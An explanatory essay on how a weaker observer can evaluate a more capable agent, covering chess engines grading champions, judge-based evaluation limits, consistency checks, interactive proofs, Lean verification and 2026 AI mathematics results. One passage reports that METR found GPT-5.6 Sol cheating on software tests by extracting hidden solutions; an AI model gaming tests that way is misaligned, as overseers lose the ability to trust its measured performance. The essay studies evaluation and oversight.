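Chess offers a test of whether a weaker judge can rank stronger players. In *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, Guid and Bratko used the program Crafty to compare fourteen world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz in the 1880s to Vladimir Kramnik. Crafty's Elo rating was about 2620, lower than those of many of the champions.

Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko, computer scientists in Ljubljana, analysed 1,397 games from world chess championship matches, containing more than 37,000 positions. They skipped the first eleven moves, where modern players benefit from a century of published analysis. In every later position, the chess program Crafty searched 12 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), or 13 in the endgame, and valued each option in pawns. A champion's score was the average difference between the value of Crafty's top-rated move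 and the value of the move he played. Guid and Bratko left out positions that Crafty rated as won or lost by more than two pawns, because a player who is winning easily often prefers a safe move to the best one. The calculation took 36 computers more than ten days.

José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first with an average loss of 0.1008 pawns per move, followed by Kramnik with 0.1058. Anatoly Karpov (0.1275) and Garry Kasparov (0.1292) were close together, and Max Euwe (0.1777) and Steinitz (0.2300) came last. The scores also fit the results of games. Within games, the difference between the two players' average losses correlated with the result at 0.89. *Computers choose* (Guid and Bratko, 2006) reports that Crafty also gave Kramnik a lower loss than Veselin Topalov in the match Kramnik had just won against him.

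Many readers objected that a program rated 2620 had no business marking Kasparov. Guid and Bratko answered them with a version of the disagreement model. If each position has one best move and n inferior ones, the share of a player's moves that match the program's choice is

$$p' = p\,p_c + \frac{(1-p)(1-p_c)}{n}$$

where p is how often the player finds the best move and p_c is how often the program does. With a single inferior move, this is the two-answer model again. With ten, a program that finds the best move 70% of the time gives players who find it 90%, 80% and 70% of the time scores of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All three are far too low, but they are in the right order, and the player who is exactly as good as the program gets no favours.

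The reply depends on the program's mistakes being independent of the players', which the sceptics doubted. To test this, Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) repeated the analysis at every search depth from 2 to 12 plies, since a chess program gets weaker as it looks less far ahead. The scores changed a great deal, but Capablanca stayed at the top and Euwe and Steinitz at the bottom even at the shallowest depths. The researchers also drew 100 random samples of 500 positions for each player, and Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth. Players with similar scores did change places.

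*Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, by Guid and Bratko, checked Crafty's rankings against three stronger programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. Each program scored Capablanca, Euwe, Steinitz and a control group of more than 20,000 positions from the other champions' games. All three put these four in the same order as Crafty had, at every search depth. Rybka 3 then scored all fourteen champions and produced a very similar list, except that it ranked Kasparov above Karpov, where Crafty had done the opposite, and rated Bobby Fischer much higher than Crafty had. The weaker judge was therefore reliable about large differences between players but not about small ones. If Rybka 3's rating of Fischer was right, Crafty's was also wrong by more than chance would explain.

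None of this gives an absolute scale. Kasparov's score measures only how far his choices differ from those of one program at one depth, though one reader absurdly took it to mean that Crafty would gain a pawn on him every eight moves. The two Rybkas gave average scores quite unlike those of Crafty and Shredder. Programs also disagree about single positions. Ten programs and versions gave one position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca values from −0.35 to +0.20 pawns, so they disagreed even about which player was ahead.

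Playing style is a more serious limit. Capablanca liked simple positions, and everyone makes fewer mistakes in those. Guid and Bratko tried to allow for this by counting a position as complex if the program kept changing its choice of move as it looked further ahead and the changes mattered. When they estimated the champions' scores for positions of equal complexity, Kramnik moved ahead of Capablanca, with 0.1053 against 0.1110 (lower is better).

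Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta, in *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, argue that such scores measure differences between a player and a program, and that when the program is wrong and the player right, the method counts the mistake against the player. They also give an example of how much the positions matter. Karpov shared first place in a strong tournament in Montreal in 1979, although his moves matched Rybka 3's choices only 49.9% of the time, by far the lowest figure among the ten players. The average in recent championship play was 57.5%. But the best move was harder to pick out in Karpov's games, and after allowing for this, Regan and colleagues expected a player of championship standard to match Rybka only 51.1% of the time. Karpov had therefore played at about that standard. Rybka 3 was an excellent judge by the standards of the time, so a raw count of mistakes can mislead an observer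 even when the judge is strong.

The AI researcher Jean-Marc Alliot later used a strong engine on 640 processors to grade more than two million positions from 26,000 of the champions' games. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) reports that he used the grades to predict results between players who never met. For instance, he predicted that Magnus Carlsen would have beaten Vasily Smyslov by 57 to 43.

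The part of the chess work most relevant to recognising a superintelligence may be a small experiment at the end of the original paper. Guid and Bratko used Crafty to score the moves of five of the strongest programs of the day in their matches against top human players. The programs' average losses ran from 0.0617 to 0.0904 pawns, all lower than Capablanca's. Deep Blue's was 0.0757. A weaker judge had apparently identified exceptional players. But each program had played only four to eight games, and three of the five matches had ended level, which suggests that those programs were not much stronger than their opponents. Chess programs of that period also worked in broadly similar ways, so Crafty may have scored these programs well because they chose moves as it did.

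### Good choices that look like mistakes

Søren Riis, a computer scientist in London and former competitive chess player, used particular moves to argue against Crafty as a judge in *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006). One was Fischer's rook capture against Bent Larsen. Crafty marked it down by 0.41 pawns and ranked a bishop capture higher, though Fischer's move was the only one that led to a clear win. Another was a bishop move with which Kasparov crushed Nigel Short. Crafty marked it down by more than two pawns and did not include it among its twenty best moves. Riis expected Crafty to rank programs stronger than itself in reverse order of strength, because the stronger a program is, the less it plays like Crafty.

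That prediction goes too far. Most disagreements between a weak player and a very strong one come from the weak player's ordinary mistakes. A still stronger player would avoid those mistakes too, so it need not disagree with the weak player more often. But Riis is right about positions in which the judge cannot see why the best move works. The judge is wrong about these more than half the time, as on the hard questions in the exam, and so gives better players lower marks. A champion who seeks out such positions will look worse than one who avoids them.

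Riis also doubted that even a perfect judge could measure skill by counting mistakes. If a position is drawn with best play, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against a perfect opponent. Against a human, some of those moves set difficult problems, and which ones do depends on the opponent. An observer who scores moves by their value against perfect play can't detect the skill of choosing the difficult ones.

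The best-known example is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's five-game Go match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone so far from where professionals would expect one that it looked like a mistake. DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, later reported that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

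People tell this story as a lesson in humility, but it should include the fourth game of the match. After a brilliant move by Lee, AlphaGo again played several moves that looked like mistakes, but this time they were mistakes, and it lost the game. Observers could tell which strange moves were strong only from how each game developed.

Most work has no final score of this kind. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that testing AI against human experts' judgement works well while the AI is worse than the experts, and fails without warning once it is better. He imagines people in 1970 measuring chess programs by having grandmasters grade their moves. The grades would have matched the programs' real strength for decades. By the late 1990s they would have begun to mislead, because the moves grandmasters approved of were no longer always the ones that won.

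His medical example is an AI that can see a cancer on a scan where no doctor can. Suppose doctors look at 1,000 scans and mark 30 as showing cancer, and another 20 show tumours too faint for any doctor to see. Measured against the doctors' labels, a program that flags only the 30 gets a perfect score, while a better program that flags all 50 scores worse because the 20 tumours the doctors missed count as false alarms.

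In this case the correct diagnosis eventually becomes clear, because some of the 20 patients will have a visible tumour a year later. Manheim doubts that anyone would go back and check, and he thinks the problem is worse for treatment. If an AI recommends a drug that doctors believe would harm the patient, they will reject the advice, and nobody will find out whether it would have worked. That is too pessimistic about mild disagreements, where doctors could assign patients at random to the AI's choice or their own and compare the results. It is more plausible for drastic disagreements, because no hospital would run a trial of a treatment that all its doctors expected to kill people. Those may be the cases in which a far abler agent would differ most from the doctors.

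### How many known answers a weak judge can replace

Checking outcomes is slow and expensive, so evaluators would like to check a few and let a judge handle the rest. They can measure the judge's bias by comparing its verdicts with known answers on a small set of questions, then correct its verdicts on a much larger set.

Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no such correction can reduce the number of known answers needed by more than half. An evaluator who would have needed 1,000 known answers to measure the model's accuracy to a given precision still needs at least 500, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

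The two-answer model shows where the limit comes from, and that the usual saving is smaller. With unlimited free verdicts, the share of known answers that the evaluator saves is the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the mistakes are independent, this comes to

$$\frac{b(1-b)(2a-1)^2}{d(1-d)}$$

where d is the apparent error rate, as before. When judge and agent are both 99% accurate, the saving is 49%, just under the limit. When both are 80% accurate it is 26%. An 80% judge saves 17% on an agent with 90% accuracy and only 2% on one with 99%. By then nearly all the mistakes the judge reports are its own, so its verdicts hardly help to find the agent's.

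Finding out whether a superior agent is more accurate than the observer is easier than measuring how accurate it is, because the observer can ignore the questions on which they agree. When they disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. If they are equally accurate, each will be right in half of these cases, even if their mistakes overlap heavily. So the observer can choose disagreements at random, settle them by some independent means and count who was right. If the two were equally accurate, the agent would be right in all of the first ten only once in 1,024 times.

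If the 80% observer and the 99% agent make independent mistakes, they disagree on about 206 questions in 1,000, and the agent is right on 198 of them. An observer who counts every disagreement as the agent's mistake will conclude that the agent is wrong about a fifth of the time, but working out who was right in a dozen of these cases would show that the agent is far more accurate.

The random choice is essential. Riis's examples from Fischer and Kasparov are settled disagreements in which the champion was right and Crafty was wrong, but he went looking for them, so they cannot show how often that happens. In the cancer example, the procedure would mean following up the patients whom the program flagged and the doctors cleared. This takes much less work than following up all 1,000, but it would not find any cancers that the doctors and the program may both have missed. The procedure fails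 when nobody can settle the disagreements, or when people can settle only the easy ones.

### Checks that need no answer key

An observer can find some of an agent's mistakes without knowing any correct answers, by asking questions whose answers have to fit together. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this to three tasks in which people cannot easily tell whether an answer is right. They found contradictions in all of them:

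- A chess engine gave opposite verdicts on two boards that were equivalent under the rules.
- GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, forecast sports records that would improve and then get worse again, though a record can only stand or be broken.
- An AI judge refused bail to a defendant, then granted it after the researchers added a serious crime to his criminal record.

If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if the observer can't tell which. The contradictions therefore give a minimum for the true error rate. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 separate pairs of questions and contradicts itself on 60 pairs. At least 60 of its 2,000 answers are wrong, so its error rate is at least 3%. Unlike the apparent error rate, this minimum doesn't depend on the observer judging each answer correctly, as long as the observer is right that the answers conflict. Recognising a conflict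 usually takes much less skill than answering the questions. A beginner who can't tell who is winning a chess position can still see that turning the board round and swapping the colours should make no difference.

An agent can pass every consistency check without being capable. A chess program that rates every position as equal never contradicts itself, but its ratings are useless. An agent that applies one false belief everywhere can be just as consistent. Passing many checks is some evidence of ability only if the agent also gives definite and varied answers, which an ignorant agent would struggle to keep consistent. A contradiction doesn't prove that the agent is less capable than the observer either, since Fluri and colleagues could find contradictions whether or not a model was superhuman at the task. An observer who wants to compare themselves with the agent should take the same checks,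 and may find their own answers less consistent.

Arbital describes a further standard called efficiency. An agent is efficient relative to an observer if it never makes a mistake that the observer can predict. Its estimate of a house price may still be £20,000 wrong, but the observer could not have said beforehand whether it was too high or too low. Otherwise, the observer could have corrected the estimate and done better than the agent.

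An observer can test whether an agent's apparent mistakes are real by letting it make a long series of choices and overruling a random half of those that look wrong. The observer then compares the results of the two halves, which requires an agreed measure of success. If overruling the agent makes things worse on average, its apparent mistakes were mostly good choices. The observer should also compare results for each kind of choice separately, since an agent can be better overall and still have a weakness that the observer could correct. For example, someone who improves a chess program's results by overruling it in one type of endgame has found an area where the program is not efficient.

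Efficiency is relative to the observer, so the test cannot measure how far ahead the agent is. A beginner who overrules either a decent club player or the best chess program in the world will lose more games as a result.

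## Problems the observer can check but cannot solve

An observer who cannot solve a problem may still be able to tell whether someone else's solution is right. In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 2^67 − 1, a number with 21 digits, is not prime, but his method did not reveal its factors, the smaller whole numbers that multiply to make it. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole found them in 1903:

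$$2^{67}-1 = 147{,}573{,}952{,}589{,}676{,}412{,}927 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$$

Cole reportedly said the search had taken him "three years of Sundays", but anyone who knows long multiplication can check the result in a few minutes. Factoring is therefore a checkable problem, meaning one whose solution is much easier to verify than to find.

### Finding and checking

The simplest way to factor a number is to divide it by each prime in turn. For 8,051 this takes 23 divisions, the last of which shows that it equals 83 times 97. Much better methods exist, but the work still grows quickly with the length of the number. In 2020, Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored a 250-digit number, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. A laptop can check the answer in far less than a second by multiplying the two factors.

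Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem, such as the square or the cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check with a fast method. "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is one such question, and the evidence is 83.

Most researchers believe that some NP problems can't be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026 OpenAI released what it called a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long solving some of them must take. Experts were only beginning to work out what the result meant, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). An observer therefore can't be sure that a problem is hard just because everyone they know finds it hard.

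The observer also has to control where the problem comes from. Someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product even if they cannot factor large numbers, so an agent that factors a number it supplied itself has not demonstrated any ability to factor. The observer can prevent this by multiplying two secret primes and giving the agent only the product.

Often an observer can check only one of the two possible answers to a yes-or-no question. If an agent says a van can visit 50 addresses in under 100 miles, it can prove this by showing a route. If it says no such route exists, it is making a claim about every possible route, and nobody knows a way to always prove such claims with short evidence.

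### The two-ball test

An observer can test some claims that come with no evidence by asking questions to which only the observer knows the answer. Suppose a colour-blind observer has two balls that look identical to them, and an agent claims that one is red and the other green. The observer can proceed like this:

1. They hold one ball in each hand and let the agent look.
2. They hide the balls and toss a coin where the agent can't see it. If it lands heads, they swap the balls, and otherwise they leave them alone.
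3. They show the balls again, and the agent says whether they have changed hands.
4. They compare the agent's reply with the coin toss and repeat the procedure.

If the balls look identical to the agent too, it can only guess whether the observer has swapped them, and it will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

The observer still can't see any difference between the balls, but they did the swapping themselves, so they can check the agent's replies against their private record of the swaps.

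Twenty correct replies show that the agent can tell the balls apart, but not how. One ball may have a scratch. The agent may also be reading the observer's face, so it is better to have the balls shown by a second person who doesn't know how the coin landed. The coin also matters because people who try to choose at random fall into patterns that an agent could learn.

Requiring a perfect score would be too strict for an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. An agent that is right 95% of the time gets all 20 rounds right in only 36% of tests. If the observer sets the pass mark at 18 correct replies, this agent passes 92% of the time, while a guesser passes about once in 5,000 tests.

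Medical research has produced something close to a real two-ball test. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a program could tell men from women using photographs of the retina, the back of the eye. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it would correctly identify which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known how to do this, but the researchers could check the program's answers against the patients' records.

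### Proving that two networks differ

In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson described a mathematical version of the two-ball test. They replaced the balls with graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs have the same structure, or are "isomorphic", if someone can rename the dots of one so that its lines match those of the other.

If two graphs have the same structure, the list of new names proves it. If they don't, the observer would have to rule out every renaming, and for 30 dots there are about 10^32. The difference can be obvious in small graphs. Six dots joined in a ring and six dots joined as two separate triangles both have six lines, with two at every dot, but no renaming turns one into the other. With hundreds of dots, the difference can be very hard to see.

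To test an agent's claim that two graphs differ in structure, the observer secretly picks one by coin toss, shuffles the names of its dots at random and asks the agent which graph it came from. If the structures differ, an agent with enough computing power can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either graph, so even a superintelligence can only guess. If the agent answers correctly in 20 such tests, the observer can be confident that no renaming of the dots would make the graphs identical, without having checked any renamings itself.

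Modern programs can compare most graphs quickly, so passing this test would not be impressive. The test matters because it lets the observer verify a claim that something does not exist.

### What a weak verifier can learn from a powerful prover

The graph test is an example of an interactive proof, a kind of proof that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. A weak but honest verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. The questions must allow an honest prover to almost always convince the verifier of a true claim, but give any prover, however clever, only a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

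In 1990 Adi Shamir determined which questions this method can settle by proving that two classes of questions, IP and PSPACE, are identical. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that interactive proofs can settle when the verifier has to work fast but can toss coins. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

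PSPACE contains every problem in NP and probably many more. One that is probably outside NP is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. One winning sequence of moves does not prove this, because the opponent could reply differently, and a plan that covers every reply may be far too long to read.

The proof builds on a method that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had found shortly before. A small case shows how it works. A lamp has two switches, x and y, each of which is 0 (off) or 1 (on), and it lights if at least one is on. An observer wants to know how many settings light it. The formula

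$$f(x,y) = x + y - xy$$

equals 1 for each setting that lights the lamp and 0 for the other, so the answer is the sum of f over all four settings. The agent claims that the sum is 3, and the observer checks the claim as follows:

1. The agent adds f(x,0) and f(x,1) and sends the result, g(x) = x + 1. The observer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3.
2. The observer picks a random whole number from 0 to 96, say 10, and works out that g(10) = 11. It doesn't matter that no switch has a setting of 10, because the formula still gives a value.
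3. The agent sends f with x fixed at 10, which is h(y) = 10 − 9y. The observer checks that h(0) + h(1) = 11.
4. The observer picks another random number, say 5, and finds that h(5) = −35. They then put 10 and 5 into the original formula, which also gives −35, and accept the claim.

If the agent had falsely claimed that the sum was 4, it would have had to send a false g whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false g and the true one agree on at most one of the 97 numbers. Unless the observer picks that number, the agent has to defend a wrong value with another lie, and the last step exposes it. The agent's chance of escaping is at most 2 in 97, and the observer can make it as small as they like by picking from a larger range.

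Anyone can count the four settings of two switches. A lamp with 100 switches has about 10^30 settings, but the observer still needs only one round per switch. More complicated lamps give curves instead of straight lines, and two different curves of this kind can cross only a limited number of times.

Shamir's theorem depends on strong assumptions. Someone has to state the question in exact mathematical terms, which nobody can do for "Will this policy make people happier?" The observer has to calculate correctly and keep each random number secret until the agent has committed to a reply. The theorem also assumes that the prover has unlimited computing power. No physical agent does, so an agent may fail to prove a true claim if the problem is too large. A successful proof shows the observer that the claim is true, but not why.

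### Proof checkers

Mathematicians who want to check a proof they don't trust usually use a proof checker, which is simpler than an interactive proof. This program goes through the proof line by line and confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The agent has to write its proof in a formal language. Lean, the best-known system of this kind, does the final checking with a small core program called the kernel.

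Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, uses Lean to mark AI models' attempts at 68 problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still unsolved in August 2026. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the model works in a sealed environment with no internet connection. A program called Comparator then checks that the model has proved exactly the statement it received, used only the permitted axioms and produced a proof that the kernel accepts. Epoch has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment, but not the model. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that Lean surely contains bugs, but that Epoch's staff expect it to accept a false proof extremely rarely.

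A greater risk is that the formal statement is not the one people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a translation that uses them without excluding zero is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An agent could disprove that version in one line, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof. A person therefore has to check that the formal statement has the intended meaning. This is far easier than proving it, but an observer who doesn't know the mathematics will have to rely on someone who does.

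The largest test of proof checkers so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof a day later. They used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument.

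*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the theorem also matched the library's own statement of the hypothesis, which makes a mistranslation unlikely. At the start of December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the problem. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said that no human yet fully understood the proof.

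A Lean proof can also differ from the argument people read. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times reported that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the two did not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Until someone resolves this, mathematicians who read the paper are studying an argument that Lean has not verified.

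### What AI systems had solved by the end of 2026

Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main catalogue of Erdős problems, chose the 68 problems in Epoch's test because he thought them especially difficult and interesting. Epoch gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. It solved some of these five in only some of its attempts. For example, it solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, but problem 74 in all six.

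By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI. Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on October 6. A model that OpenAI had not released produced the manuscripts, which OpenAI sorted into 372 groups of related results.

Some of the manuscripts have been checked much more thoroughly than others. OpenAI withdrew three within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error ruined the argument in one and affected two related papers, and the company also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but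 expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is most worried about the results without Lean proofs.

For those results, people have to read the manuscripts, and some mathematicians found them almost unreadable. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article, OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture simplified the work of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist. In late November nobody had yet verified that proof, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it. Outside mathematicians had even less information about OpenAI's claim, made on October 26, to have proved part of the Yang–Mills problem in mathematical physics. The company had given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists and had not published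 it.

Biologists rarely have a test as decisive as a proof checker. On September 23, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery that Claude had made with "only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude had spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked 20 to study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One copy noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, one of the genes was next to a string of short DNA repeats. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

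Any biologist with the DNA sequence can confirm that it contains the repeats. Finding out what they do takes laboratory work, and Anthropic said their function was still unknown. Establishing that the discovery was new is harder still. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that biologists already knew of the enzyme itself, and that Anthropic claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise other parts of the system, including the repeats and a second protein.

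Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. He had shared drafts of it with Claude through his private account. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says that Anthropic may have trained the model on information connected with his work, or that its scientists may have contributed more knowledge and direction than the announcement suggested. He finds the second explanation more plausible, and says he cannot show that Anthropic deliberately took anything. He and Anthropic may also have found the system independently. Examining the DNA cannot settle the dispute, because the sequence would be the same in each case.

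### From a solved problem to a more capable agent

A correct solution proves that a solution exists and that the agent could present it. Before concluding that the agent is more capable than they are, the observer has to rule out other ways the agent could have got the solution.

A system that produces a solution to an open problem may have found it in something it had read. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. In fact, as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts, the model had searched for and found published solutions that Bloom hadn't known about, which was still useful. Epoch guards against this by using only questions that were open in August 2026 and models whose training data ends earlier. That rules out solutions published later, though Bloom could still have missed an obscure older paper.

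People may also have supplied the important ideas. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports Alpöge as saying that he found a way to adapt a 1969 proof to the whole numbers, and that Claude then worked out the crucial steps. He admits that he is not yet an expert in those steps. If his account is accurate, Claude did mathematics that he could not have dictated to it, which is good evidence of ability even though it did not work alone. The evidence for this division of labour is weaker than the evidence for the theorem, because it comes largely from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic.

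OpenAI says nearly every manuscript in its October release came from one agent answering one prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. Epoch's runs are better evidence on this point because its staff chose the conditions and Astra worked without human help.

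Large amounts of computing power could also explain a system's success. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*. That is about a hundred years of continuous work by a single agent. This counts against the system if the observer wants to know whether one agent reasons better than one mathematician, but an observer worried about what a company could do with 10,000 agents should judge them together.

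Costs can mislead in the other direction if people count only successful attempts. Astra's solutions to problem 74 cost between $47 and $271 each, which is less than many mathematicians earn in a day. But Epoch spent over $220,000 on all its attempts with Astra, or more than $44,000 for each of the five problems Astra solved.

Failed attempts matter for the same reason. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026, one of its researchers acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI didn't disclose how many. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* called for a test on a list of problems fixed in advance, with every failure counted. Epoch's test has this form. OpenAI did give a rough total for the October release, about 4,000 problems according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written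 Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, or roughly eleven for every group of results it published. Mathematicians also fail at most open problems, so the ratio doesn't cancel the successes, but it is a reason not to assume that the model would solve the next problem.

An unsolved problem may also be easier than it sounds. Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and some stayed open because hardly anyone had tried them. When Epoch AI's staff launched an earlier collection, *FrontierMath*, they said it was hard to know how much effort people had put into the problems that AI was beginning to solve. Bloom's selection reduces this uncertainty, and it doesn't arise for the Riemann hypothesis, which leading mathematicians had attempted for more than 150 years.

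Even if none of these explanations applies, the agent may be a specialist, like the chess computer Deep Blue. Solving hard problems in many branches of mathematics shows a much wider range of skill than winning at chess, but it doesn't show that the agent can run a company or calm a frightened child.

One reason to expect AI systems to do better on checkable problems than on others is that developers often train a model by giving it problems that a computer can mark and reinforcing whatever led to correct answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this has greatly improved models' mathematics and programming, but that automatic marking is not available for many other tasks, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. Developers can therefore most easily train superhuman ability on the same problems where an observer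 can most easily verify it, so success on these problems does little to distinguish a general superintelligence from a well-trained specialist.

Failure is even harder to interpret, because the problem may be impossible for anyone. In the 1940s, Claude Shannon proved that nobody can recover a message from its encrypted form alone if the key is random, as long as the message and used only once. Every message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so even a superintelligence could only guess. Epoch accepts either a proof or a disproof, so a model doesn't fail just because a conjecture is false. But some of the 68 may have neither within the standard axioms, and others may need more computing than any agent could carry out. The models also have to write everything in Lean, which can make a proof much longer. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May 2026, the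 ordinary proof took up 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines.

An agent's failure is stronger evidence of its limits on the 17 problems that someone has already solved, since those can be solved. But most of the solutions are now public, and a later model may succeed only because it has read them.

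## Test questions harder than the examiner can answer

When an agent solves an open problem, the observer learns that the agent can do at least that much. To find out how much more it can do, the observer needs questions of graded difficulty, including some that the agent fails.

Any fixed set of questions has a maximum score, and if two agents both reach it, that is no evidence that they are equally good. For example, an ordinary laptop can find the best delivery route with ten stops, and no agent could do better.

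The strongest AI models have reached the ceiling on several hard tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 was the hardest level of Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. When the tier opened in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set of 43 problems. Astra then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A far better mathematician could have beaten Astra's score by only 2.4 percentage points.

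A test becomes imprecise before anyone gets full marks, because few questions remain that the best agents might fail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could do some of the hardest. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model was clearly better than earlier ones, but the test couldn't determine by how much.

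By May 2026 METR was calling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how it counted the tasks on which the model had cheated, for instance by extracting hidden solutions. The range is probably so wide partly because, with so few long tasks, reclassifying a handful of results could change the estimate a lot.

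The 16-hour limit applied to that set of tasks. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newer measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR had added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer. These tasks raise the limit, but an estimated time is weaker evidence of difficulty than a measured one, and there is no time to measure if no human can do the task.

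### Why past test-takers cannot grade an unsolved question

Examiners usually judge how hard a question is by who gets it right. Item response theory, the standard method in psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities), does this with a formula. In its simplest version, the chance that someone answers a question correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. Given a table of who answered what, a statistician finds the abilities and difficulties that fit it best. Epoch's Capabilities Index uses a version of this method to place AI models on one scale, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

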